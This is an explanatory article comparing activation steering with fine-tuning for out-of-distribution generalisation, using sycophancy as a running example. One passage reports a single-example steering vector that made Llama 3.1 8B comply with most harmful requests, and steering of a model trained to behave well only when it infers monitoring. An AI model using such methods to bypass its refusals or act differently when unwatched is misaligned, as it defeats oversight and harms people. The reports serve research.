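# Activation steering as an alternative to fine-tuning for out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

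## What fine-tuning and steering change, and what out-of-distribution means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. After training a model, developers often want to change its behaviour, for example to make it more truthful or to stop it agreeing with whatever a user believes. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on example answers. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Activation steering, a newer method that several research groups developed independently around 2023, leaves the weights unchanged and edits the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes each time it processes a text.

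Fine-tuning and steering both start from a set of examples, and both can work well on new inputs that resemble those examples. Inputs that do not resemble them are harder to handle, and they are unavoidable because nobody can collect examples of everything users will type. Some researchers have argued that steering works better on such inputs. Their argument depends on what each method changes inside the network and on what "unlike the examples" means.

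### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" two words before. The second part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately.

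Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h″ goes on to the next layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the equations in this form, omitting a rescaling step for simplicity. Unrolled over all layers, they make the vector at any depth equal to the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; the layers exchange information through it. The value of the stream at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into one score for every token in the vocabulary,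 and a standard function (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token accordingly, appends it to the text and starts again.

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can add a vector to it just as a layer does. Elhage and colleagues point out that added information persists unless a later layer deletes it. A vector added at layer 13 therefore enters the computations of layer 14 and later layers.

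Adding a vector to the stream can be useful because the stream's entries often have an orderly relation to things people care about. Researchers have found that a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space, so that moving the activation along that direction makes the related behaviour more or less likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions, using refusal as an example, that a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often may not be the only structure through which the model represents refusal, or a complete one.

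### Weights, prompt, activations

A language model computes the probability of the next token from its weights and the input text, producing activations along the way. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes only the input, and steering changes the activations while the model is running. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviour to a landscape that each text crosses along a path. In this picture, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

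In its simplest form, steering replaces the activation h at one layer with h + αv, where v is a fixed steering vector and α is an adjustable strength that can be positive, negative or zero. v is often the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it.

Ostermann and colleagues compare the methods on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (whether several adaptations combine cleanly), usability and reversibility. They recommend changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and permanent, and steering when it should be local, conditional or temporary. They say that full fine-tuning can generalise within its training distribution, but that the evidence on whether steering by difference vectors generalises is mixed or thin. They based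 their ratings on earlier literature, not new experiments, and call them indicative.

Fine-tuning, like steering, changes activations, since new weights produce new intermediate numbers. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use this to compare all the methods. For any input, they subtract the original model's activation from the adapted model's and call the difference the adaptation field. At the layer of the edit, a steering vector produces the same field, αv, for every input, while fine-tuning can produce a field that varies from one input to the next. The methods therefore differ in which changes to the activations they can produce and in how people arrive at those changes.

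### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts x paired with desired answers y. For each token yₜ of the answer, the training program computes the probability P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) that the model assigns to it, given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. Using gradient descent, the program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the sum, and repeats. This objective has no term for the behaviour the examples are meant to illustrate, so any change in the weights that makes the answer tokens more probable improves it.

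Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each adapted version is as large as the original model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns an update BA, so that the layer computes W₀z + BAz for an input vector z. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

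Steering involves far fewer numbers than fine-tuning. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers, all of which full fine-tuning may change. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for the same matrix, or one 256th as many. A steering vector for a model of that width has 4,096 numbers, and one vector can be enough for the entire model, whereas each transformer layer contains several weight matrices. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, Gröger and colleagues count about 0.04 million trainable numbers when they learn one vector per layer, against 9.2 million for rank-8 LoRA on every linear projection in every layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes the usual reduction as smaller, often an order of magnitude. LoRA also adds a term, BAz, that depends on the incoming vector z, while a steering vector is the same for every input.

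### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Machine-learning researchers normally split their data at random, train on one portion and test on the other. This test is in-distribution because the test items, though new, come from the same source as the training data and share its peculiarities. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, and the term means little unless the difference is specified.

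Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy example to show why a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network could solve the task using either shape or location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

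They use such cases to classify the features a network may rely on. An overfitting feature works on the training items but fails even on an in-distribution test. A shortcut feature passes the in-distribution test but fails out of distribution. The intended feature works on both tests. "Shortcut", "spurious feature" and "incidental feature" all mean a property that accompanies the target in the training data without being the target.

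### The running example: sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they would like to hear. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions about it. In one, a Sikh user called Harjit describes a deep commitment to the teachings of the Gurus and asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more. Option (A), the sycophantic choice, endorses those teachings as essential to spiritual fulfilment, while option (B) calls them noble but not the only route.

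A developer who wants less sycophancy can use a thousand A/B questions, each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic option, for either fine-tuning or steering. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the letter for the non-sycophantic option. Steering runs the model on each question twice, once with each letter filled in as the answer. These two texts form a contrast pair, and the developer computes a vector from the difference in activations. The developer's goal, however, is less flattery in conversation, such as when a user says they believe in crystal healing and asks whether the assistant does too. To test for this, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-text replies from 0 to 10 on how far they put agreement with the user's beliefs above honesty and accuracy.

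Researchers have tested several shifts besides the one from lettered answers to conversation. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts generalisation into six types, including generalisation across tasks, languages and domains. Five shifts matter for comparing steering with fine-tuning, and the sycophancy example can illustrate each.

| Shift | Examples behind the intervention | Test inputs |
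|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Questions with options (A) and (B) | Questions that call for a free-text reply |
| Prompt wording | Questions with neutral standing instructions | The same questions after an instruction to be agreeable |
| Language | English questions | Korean questions |
| Task | Opinions that the user has stated | Factual questions that invite a popular misconception |
| Removal of an incidental feature | The sycophantic option is nearly always (A) | The letters fall at random |

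In all five rows, the inputs change but the right response to any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Real tests often combine several of these changes. For example, Panickssery and colleagues wrote their open-ended sycophancy questions by hand to cover a broader range of cases, so the subject matter changed along with the answer format.

Researchers can measure how much of a steering method's effect carries over from one language to others. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared steering methods on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They scored each reply for expression of the target concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and combined the three scores into one. Retention is the average improvement over the unmodified model in the four other languages, divided by the improvement in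 English. A method that gains 0.8 points in English and an average of 0.6 in the other languages retains 75 per cent. A weak method that gains 0.2 in every language retains 100 per cent, so reports of retention should include the absolute gains.

### Overfitting to the letter

If (A) is the sycophantic option in 900 of the thousand training questions, a model that learns always to answer (B) is right 90 per cent of the time, and it scores the same on held-out questions with the same imbalance. Its score drops to 50 per cent if the options are lettered at random, and to 10 per cent if the imbalance is reversed. A model that has learned to discount the user's stated belief would do equally well on all three tests, but the first test alone is not enough to distinguish the two models reliably. In conversation there are no lettered options, so the rule about (B) does not apply, and the fine-tuned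 model may go on agreeing about the crystals exactly as before.

The letter is only the most obvious cue a model could learn. If many of the other questions open with a self-introduction, as Harjit's does, a model might learn to withhold agreement from people who announce a religion or a political outlook. It would pass a test with random letters but still overpraise a user's mediocre poem. Plain overfitting is a different problem, which an ordinary held-out test would reveal, because a model that had memorised the answer to Harjit's question would fail on the next unfamiliar A/B item.

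A steering vector can also pick up such features. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations on their questions always separate by answer letter, whether or not they also separate by behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) attributes some of the variation in steering's effects to which letter stood for the target answer.

The claim examined here comes from the same experiments on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that steering may generalise better out of distribution than basic supervised fine-tuning of the entire model, because it acts on representations of behaviour that the model has already learned. One of them, Turner (2023), wrote without qualification in *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* that steering "generalizes better than finetuning". Turner argued that steering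 changes how a model uses its existing machinery, while fine-tuning rewires it, and that fine-tuning gains nothing more from an A/B question once the model predicts the letter with certainty.

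## Computing a steering vector from contrasting examples

The simplest steering vectors need no training. A program runs the model on contrasting texts, records some of its activations and does arithmetic on them. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two. Making a vector takes less computation because it doesn't require calculating how the weights should change.

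### The procedure

The two texts of a contrast pair are identical except for the answer letter at the end, as with Harjit's question. Panickssery and colleagues compute a steering vector from a set of such pairs as follows.

1. Run the model once on each text, without generating anything.
2. Record one activation per text: the residual stream after a chosen layer, at the token of the answer letter.
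3. For each pair, subtract the activation for the opposite behaviour from the activation for the target behaviour.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector.
5. When the model answers a new prompt, multiply the vector by the strength and add it to the residual stream at the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the two activations for pair i, and there are n pairs, the vector is

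v = (1/n) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

and the last step replaces h with h + αv, as before.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is the difference in means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean for the texts that show the behaviour and μ⁻ is the mean for the others. Matching the texts up differently would leave v unchanged, but pairing ensures that every question appears once on each side of the subtraction.

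The vector meant to represent sycophancy is based on a single letter, but the activation at that letter seems to reflect some preparation for the argument that follows. Panickssery and colleagues checked what Llama 2 writes after the letter. With the sycophantic letter filled in on Harjit's question, the model continues as a Sikh who agrees completely, whereas with the other letter it writes that many other paths can lead to fulfilment.

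### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose activations had only three coordinates. The first measures sycophancy, the second is +1 after the letter A and −1 after B, and the third depends on the topic of the question. In a real model, each of these would be a direction spread over thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same. Two contrast pairs might look like this:

| Question | Sycophantic option | Activation, sycophantic answer | Activation, other answer | Difference |
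|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | (A) | (3, 1, 5) | (0, −1, 5) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Taxes | (B) | (2, −1, −4) | (1, 1, −4) | (1, −2, 0) |

The average difference is (2, 0, 0), so only the sycophancy component remains. The topic cancels within each pair because both texts ask the same question. The letter cancels only when we average across pairs, because its differences of +2 and −2 average to zero.

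If we relabel the options on the tax question so that (A) is sycophantic there too, its difference becomes (1, 2, 0) and the average becomes (2, 2, 0), with equal sycophancy and letter coordinates. With many pairs, the letter coordinate of the average is 2(2p − 1), where p is the share of pairs in which (A) is the sycophantic option. In the earlier case of 900 questions out of a thousand, p is 0.9, so if the sycophancy coordinate still averages 2, the vector is (2, 1.6, 0).

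Subtracting this vector from an activation of (2, 0, 1), in a conversation about crystals, gives (0, −1.6, 1). This removes the sycophancy, as intended, but also moves the activation towards the letter B in a conversation that has no answer letters. The shift might be harmless or might disturb the reply, depending on how later layers use that coordinate. Still, the vector keeps its full sycophancy component however unevenly the letters are distributed, unlike a fine-tuned model that has learned only the letter.

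Balancing the letters does not control for other properties that accompany the behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as ways in which the two sets of texts often differ, and any consistent difference enters the average. (Even a bias towards particular letters can survive balancing, as Braun notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).) Careful researchers therefore match their pairs on several properties at once. For each of five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs with the same length, topic and grammatical structure, and rescales the average difference to length one. It reverses the sign of this vector to steer towards the low end of a trait.

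Sometimes no matched pairs exist, for example when the behaviour is a habit that appears occasionally in a model's own reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which subtracts the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples with the behaviour. If a fraction q of the dataset shows the behaviour, this gives (1 − q)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), the usual difference in means at a reduced length. But differences in topic are no longer guaranteed to cancel. If the examples with the behaviour are mostly about religion and the rest are mostly about taxes, the vector will also capture the difference between those topics.

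### From one pair to hundreds

The method began with Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. It uses a single pair of prompts, which can be as short as "Love" and "Hate". The program pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and multiplies the difference by a coefficient. It then adds the result at a chosen position in the user's prompt, not at every token of the reply. GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, ordinarily continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but continued it with a declaration of love when the vector was added.

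One pair was enough to change the topic of GPT-2-XL's completions. With a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90 per cent contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The effect on toxicity, a broader property, was smaller. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an open model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3. OPT's text also became less fluent.

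Panickssery and colleagues observed that Activation Addition does not work consistently across behaviours and is sensitive to the wording of prompts. Their version, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour instead of one. They argue that averaging over many varied pairs reduces noise. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually appear in, and a vector computed from that pair alone includes all these differences.

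Averaging over many pairs can bring the steering vector closer to the direction the pairs share. Suppose each pair's difference is a common vector of length 1 plus random noise of length 5, independent from pair to pair. Averaging n pairs shrinks the noise to about 5/√n, so the cosine similarity between the average and the common vector is about 1/√(1 + 25/n). Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 0.20 for one pair, 0.89 for 100 pairs and 0.97 for 400.

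Braun measured something close to this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most sets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate how well small samples do, because each subset was drawn from the same 500 pairs as the reference. They also measure only the vector's stability. If (A) is the sycophantic option in nine pairs out of ten, more pairs will give a more precise estimate of a vector that partly represents the letter A.

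Averaging over more pairs also shortens the vector, because noise adds length as well as error. In the arithmetic above, the length falls from about 5.1 with one pair to 1.1 with 100. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same pattern in practice. With more examples, the raw difference between the two groups shrank, but the model expressed the trait more strongly and its text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. The stronger expression is better evidence that the direction improved, because a shorter vector can take a larger multiplier even if its direction is no better.

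### Other ways to find a direction

Two mathematical results support using the difference in means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that the mean of h⁺ − h⁻ is the single vector v that, when added to every h⁻, brings it closest to its partner h⁺, as measured by the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². This holds for the same reason that an ordinary average minimises squared error. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, consider all affine changes to one group of activations, meaning multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a constant. They show that adding the difference in means is the smallest such change that gives the group the same mean as the other group. Both proofs are about distances between activations, so a vector that is optimal in this sense could still have a weak effect on what the model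 writes.

A common alternative is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, offers two versions. One computes the component from the pair differences, and the other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and uses all the resulting vectors. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the program flips it if the examples with the behaviour score lower along it than the examples without.

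In the toy example, both versions give a direction that mixes sycophancy with the letter. The two differences, (3, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), vary around their average mainly in the letter, so the first version gives (0.45, 0.89, 0). The midpoint version gives (0.79, 0.62, 0), which is better but still far from pure sycophancy. Balancing the letters keeps them out of the average, but it also makes the differences vary in the letter, and a principal component picks out that variation.

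Results differ on how much this matters. Im and Li compared methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, and the difference in means did best on all seven in multiple-choice tests. For refusal, its accuracy was 90 per cent, against 64 per cent for the first principal component of the differences and 80 per cent for the direction a trained linear classifier used to separate the two groups. With free-text answers, the difference in means did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. But Im and Li scaled the principal components to length one and tried multipliers only up to 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length, so some of the gap between those two methods may be due to a difference in steering strength.

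Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, searched over several layers and a range of strengths chosen for each method. The principal component of the differences beat the difference in means on all three models. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, it succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the difference in means. Their source texts had no answer letters, which may have helped the principal component. But letters cannot fully explain why principal components did badly in other tests, because they also did badly in Im and Li's free-text test, where the contrast pairs ended in written-out answers.

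A sparse autoencoder supplies steering directions without contrast pairs. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many of these vectors, called decoder vectors, match a recognisable concept. To steer, a researcher chooses one that fits the target behaviour and adds it to the residual stream.

Ye and colleagues did this by running the autoencoder on a batch of example texts, keeping the entries that were active across the whole batch, and trying each entry's decoder vector in turn. They left the rest of the activation unchanged because replacing it with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction would have introduced errors. The method requires an autoencoder trained for the model being steered, and they found no suitable one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via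 Input Optimisation* (2026), directions taken from autoencoders have shown no clear advantage over the alternatives in comparable settings.

### Adding, projecting out and setting

Once a researcher has a direction, adding it is only one of the things they can do with it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, put three operations into one framework. They first measure how much of v an activation already contains, which is c = (h·v)/(v·v). Addition changes this amount by a fixed quantity. Projecting out, also known as directional ablation, reduces it to zero. Affine steering sets it to a chosen value, measured from the average of the examples without the behaviour:

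h′ = h − cv + c₀v + βv, where c₀ = (μ⁻·v)/(v·v).

With β = 0 the activation has the same amount of v as the average example without the behaviour, and with β = 1 it has the same amount as the average example with the behaviour. In the toy example, v is (2, 0, 0) and μ⁻ is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The table shows each operation applied to a strongly sycophantic activation and a mildly sycophantic one.

| Operation | Formula | Result for (3, 0, 1) | Result for (1, 0, 1) |
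|---|---|---|---|
| Add with strength −1 | h − v | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Project out | h − cv | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Set with β = 0 | h − cv + c₀v | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 1) |

Addition leaves the first activation still sycophantic and pushes the second well past the ordinary range. Im and Li's results fit this. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The average over all questions still rose because the probability increased so much on the other questions.

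Projecting out v sets the amount of v to zero for every input, but zero has no special meaning if typical activations lie elsewhere. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out the difference in means is the smallest affine change that removes all linear correlation with a concept, provided that the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations need not satisfy either condition. When Marshall and colleagues projected out the refusal direction in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments, but it wrote coherent text with affine steering.

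Affine steering gave them more predictable control than addition, though it was still imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, the most reliable settings for refusal were about −0.5 and 1.5, somewhat beyond the theoretical values of 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to removing a concept altogether. Their concern is that a model that cannot tell toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text. The same concern applies to sycophancy, where the aim is for the model to recognise what the user wants to hear and decline to say it.

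### Where the examples come from

All these methods depend on which texts the researcher feeds in and where in those texts the program reads the activation. Ye and colleagues varied only these choices. They tested 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer, on three models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, and counted a reply as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. Steering succeeded 48 per cent of the time on average when the source text was an instruction and a question without an answer, and the program read the activation at the last token. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the source text was a finished answer that displayed the behaviour, and the program averaged the activations over all its tokens.

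Their explanation is that the useful activation occurs when the model is about to produce the behaviour, not after it has appeared. An activation at that moment also contains much incidental material, such as the question and the half-finished sentence. They therefore built more closely matched contrast pairs. One text instructs the model to talk about dogs, gives some examples, and stops partway through a new answer, just before the word "dog". The other is the same question and unfinished answer without the instruction and examples. Subtracting the second activation from the first, which they call tail subtraction, raised success with averaged vectors from 60 to 86 per cent on Gemma, from 35 to 55 on Llama 3.1 and from 58 to 73 on Qwen2.5. These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so a developer who had to fix both in advance should expect lower scores.

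Braun's results are a reason not to generalise too quickly. Braun compared seven ways of prompting for the same behaviours, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. However, Braun's tests used two-option questions, while Ye and colleagues scored free text.

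In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose taking the contrasting examples from the data on which developers fine-tuned the model. They reason that examples that taught the model when to refuse should also reveal the direction it uses for refusing. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. From each of seven safety datasets, they took 128 requests with refusals and 128 with helpful replies, and computed a difference in means. Three of the seven datasets were part of Tülu's fine-tuning data.

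They then tried to make the model comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, using prompts from five other collections. They counted a prompt as flipped if any of the tested strengths changed the response without making it incoherent. The three vectors from Tülu's own data scored between 0.924 and 0.990 on a scale where 1 means every prompt flipped. The four external vectors scored between 0.730 and 0.977.

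A control experiment makes the proposed explanation doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same base model as Tülu, but none of the seven datasets is known to have been part of its fine-tuning. Tülu's own three datasets still had a higher average than the external ones on Llama, by 0.09 compared with 0.07 on Tülu. One external dataset contained rows that Tülu's developers had left out of a dataset they otherwise used, and on Tülu it did as well as the rows they had included (0.928 against 0.924). Much of the gap on Tülu also comes from a single weak external dataset. Without it, the external average rises from 0.89 to about 0.94, against 0.96 for Tülu's own data.

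Bodin and colleagues also tried to apply the idea to models whose fine-tuning data are secret. They scored examples by how likely the model was to have trained on them and built vectors from the top 128 of each kind. On Tülu, these vectors beat vectors built from random examples by only about 0.01, and on Llama they did worse, in one case by 0.45. The experiments cover only refusal, but they suggest that choosing a good dataset works better than trying to find the model's own fine-tuning data.

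## Training an activation edit with gradients

The difference in means comes from arithmetic on recorded activations, and that arithmetic includes no check on what the model writes once the vector is in place. A developer can instead treat the entries of the vector as unknowns and use gradient descent to find the values that make the desired answers most probable. For a prompt x with answer tokens y₁ … y_T, the training program minimises

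L(v) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h ← h + v),

where h ← h + v means that the program adds v to the residual stream at a chosen layer whenever the model runs. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but adjusts the weights, while here only the entries of v can change.

When steering and fine-tuning are trained on the same loss, they are two ends of a range. Developers can move from steering towards fine-tuning by giving the edit more trainable parameters, or by letting it depend on the activation it changes. Training an edit takes longer than computing one by averaging activations, because gradients have to pass back through every layer above the edit, but it takes less compute than full fine-tuning. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) needed about 5 GPU-hours to train one vector per layer of a model with 7 billion weights, and about 80 to train all the weights.

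### A learned vector is a bias term

Many layers of a neural network compute Wz + b from an input z, where W is a weight matrix and the bias b is a vector that stays the same for every input. The output of an MLP's last matrix is added directly to the residual stream, so giving that matrix a bias b changes the stream from h′ + MLP(h′) to h′ + MLP(h′) + b. Adding b as a steering vector after that layer has the same effect. Training one steering vector for all tokens is therefore equivalent to fine-tuning a single bias term, and the developer could store the result among the model's weights. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compare it to BitFit, an older fine-tuning method that trains only biases. The equivalence is not exact if the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, or if the developer steers only some tokens.

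LoRA training can also produce an adapter that adds a nearly constant vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) averages the vectors that a trained LoRA adapter adds at 20 tokens, then uses the average as a steering vector. At early layers this vector matched the adapter on one task, though its results varied more and it generalised less well.

Training can greatly improve a vector. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which a model has to work a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. On four sets of concepts for Gemma 2 models, difference-in-means vectors averaged 0.24 in *AxBench*, while vectors that Wu and colleagues trained with the loss above averaged 0.65.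 They also searched widely for good training settings, so the gap may overstate what gradients alone contribute.

### Vectors trained on a single example

Some researchers have trained a steering vector on just one prompt. Their loss can promote an answer y⁺, suppress an answer y⁻, or do both at once:

L(v) = −log P(y⁺ | x; h ← h + v) − log(1 − P(y⁻ | x; h ← h + v)).

In one experiment, the researchers used a single harmful request to train a vector that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct open its reply by announcing a step-by-step guide. With this vector, the model complied with 93.1 per cent of the requests in the test portion of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the researchers left the vector out and wrote a similar opening into each reply, the model complied with only 30.0 per cent, so the vector evidently did more than make one phrase likely.

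How well a vector works depends heavily on the example used to train it. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained 24 vectors on different examples with the same settings. With the best vector, the model complied with 96.9 per cent of the requests, but only three vectors exceeded 70 per cent. A developer would need a few validation prompts to identify the good vectors, which is how the researchers chose the Llama vector.

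They also steered a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmless actions when the prompt implied monitoring and harmful ones otherwise. They trained vectors only on prompts where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector turned 93.4 per cent of the harmless choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83.4 per cent of the harmful choices into harmless ones. Subtracting it where the model already chose harmless actions changed only 1.1 per cent of the choices.

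A third experiment was less successful. If someone writes a false statement into the start of Gemma 2 2B's reply, the model usually follows it with a phrase like "Just kidding!" and gives the correct facts. The researchers trained vectors to suppress this self-correction. The vectors removed the phrase on new questions too, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without warning. Vectors trained on different examples of the same behaviour also pointed in very different directions, so a single example does not identify a unique direction for a behaviour.

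### Low-rank edits: LoReFT

A constant vector pushes every activation the same way. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, introduced edits that first read the activation and then decide how to change it. Its main method, LoReFT, replaces an activation h of width d with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

- R is an r × d matrix whose rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. Rh gives the activation's coordinates along these r directions.
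- W, another r × d matrix, and b, a vector of r numbers, give the values that those coordinates should have after the edit, Wh + b.
- Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns the difference between new and old coordinates back into a vector of width d.

Gradient descent learns R, W and b. The edit leaves the part of h orthogonal to the rows of R unchanged. The operations from the previous section are special cases. If W equals R, the formula adds the constant vector Rᵀb. If W is zero, it sets the r coordinates of h along the rows of R to b, and if b is also zero, it projects those directions out of h.

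An edit that depends on the activation is more flexible than a constant vector, including in ways the developer may not want. Suppose an activation's first coordinate measures sycophancy and its second is 1 when the question has lettered options and 0 in conversation. With R = (1, 0, 0), W = (1, −3, 0) and b = 0, the edit changes the first coordinate of a lettered question's activation (3, 1, 5) to 3 − 3 = 0, which removes the sycophancy. In a conversation with activation (3, 0, 1), the first coordinate stays at 3. Subtracting the constant vector (3, 0, 0) would remove the sycophancy in both cases. If all the training questions have lettered options, the two edits have the same training loss, even though only the constant vector works in conversation.

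One LoReFT edit has 2rd + r trainable parameters. With r = 8 and d = 4,096 that is 65,544, almost exactly as many as rank-8 LoRA uses for one square matrix of that width. LoReFT trains fewer parameters overall because it edits the residual stream at one point per layer, while LoRA usually changes several matrices in each layer. For LLaMA 7B, with 32 layers, the total is about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031 per cent of the model, compared with 0.826 per cent for the LoRA baseline in *ReFT*. LoReFT also edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so it does not edit the tokens of the reply.

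The method attracted attention because it did well with so few parameters.

| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight commonsense benchmarks, average accuracy | LLaMA 7B | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| Eight commonsense benchmarks, average accuracy | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| Four arithmetic benchmarks, average accuracy | LLaMA 7B | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Four arithmetic benchmarks, average accuracy | LLaMA 13B | 49.6 | 51.1 |
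| Following instructions, win rate against an older OpenAI model | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 |

*ReFT* suggests that arithmetic performance suffered because the model has to write out its reasoning, and an edit to the prompt has less influence as the reply grows longer. Most of the LoRA scores came from earlier papers. The commonsense tests were in-distribution, since the training data covered the same eight tasks. They measure how efficiently LoReFT fits a task but provide little evidence about transfer.

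Later results are mixed. LoReFT averaged 0.741 on Gemma 2 in *AxBench*, ahead of LoRA's 0.615. But when Wu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, the best LoReFT edit scored 0.44, against 0.98 for LoRA and 1.27 for a single learned vector. They say a longer search for training settings might have helped LoReFT and LoRA. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, LoReFT kept 80 per cent of its English gain in other languages, while LoRA kept 94 per cent, although LoReFT's absolute gain in those languages was still larger.

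### Letting the strength depend on the input

LoReFT learns both where to push an activation and how far. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, separate the two. Their method, CLAS, takes the direction from labelled examples, as ordinary steering does, and trains only the strength:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d.

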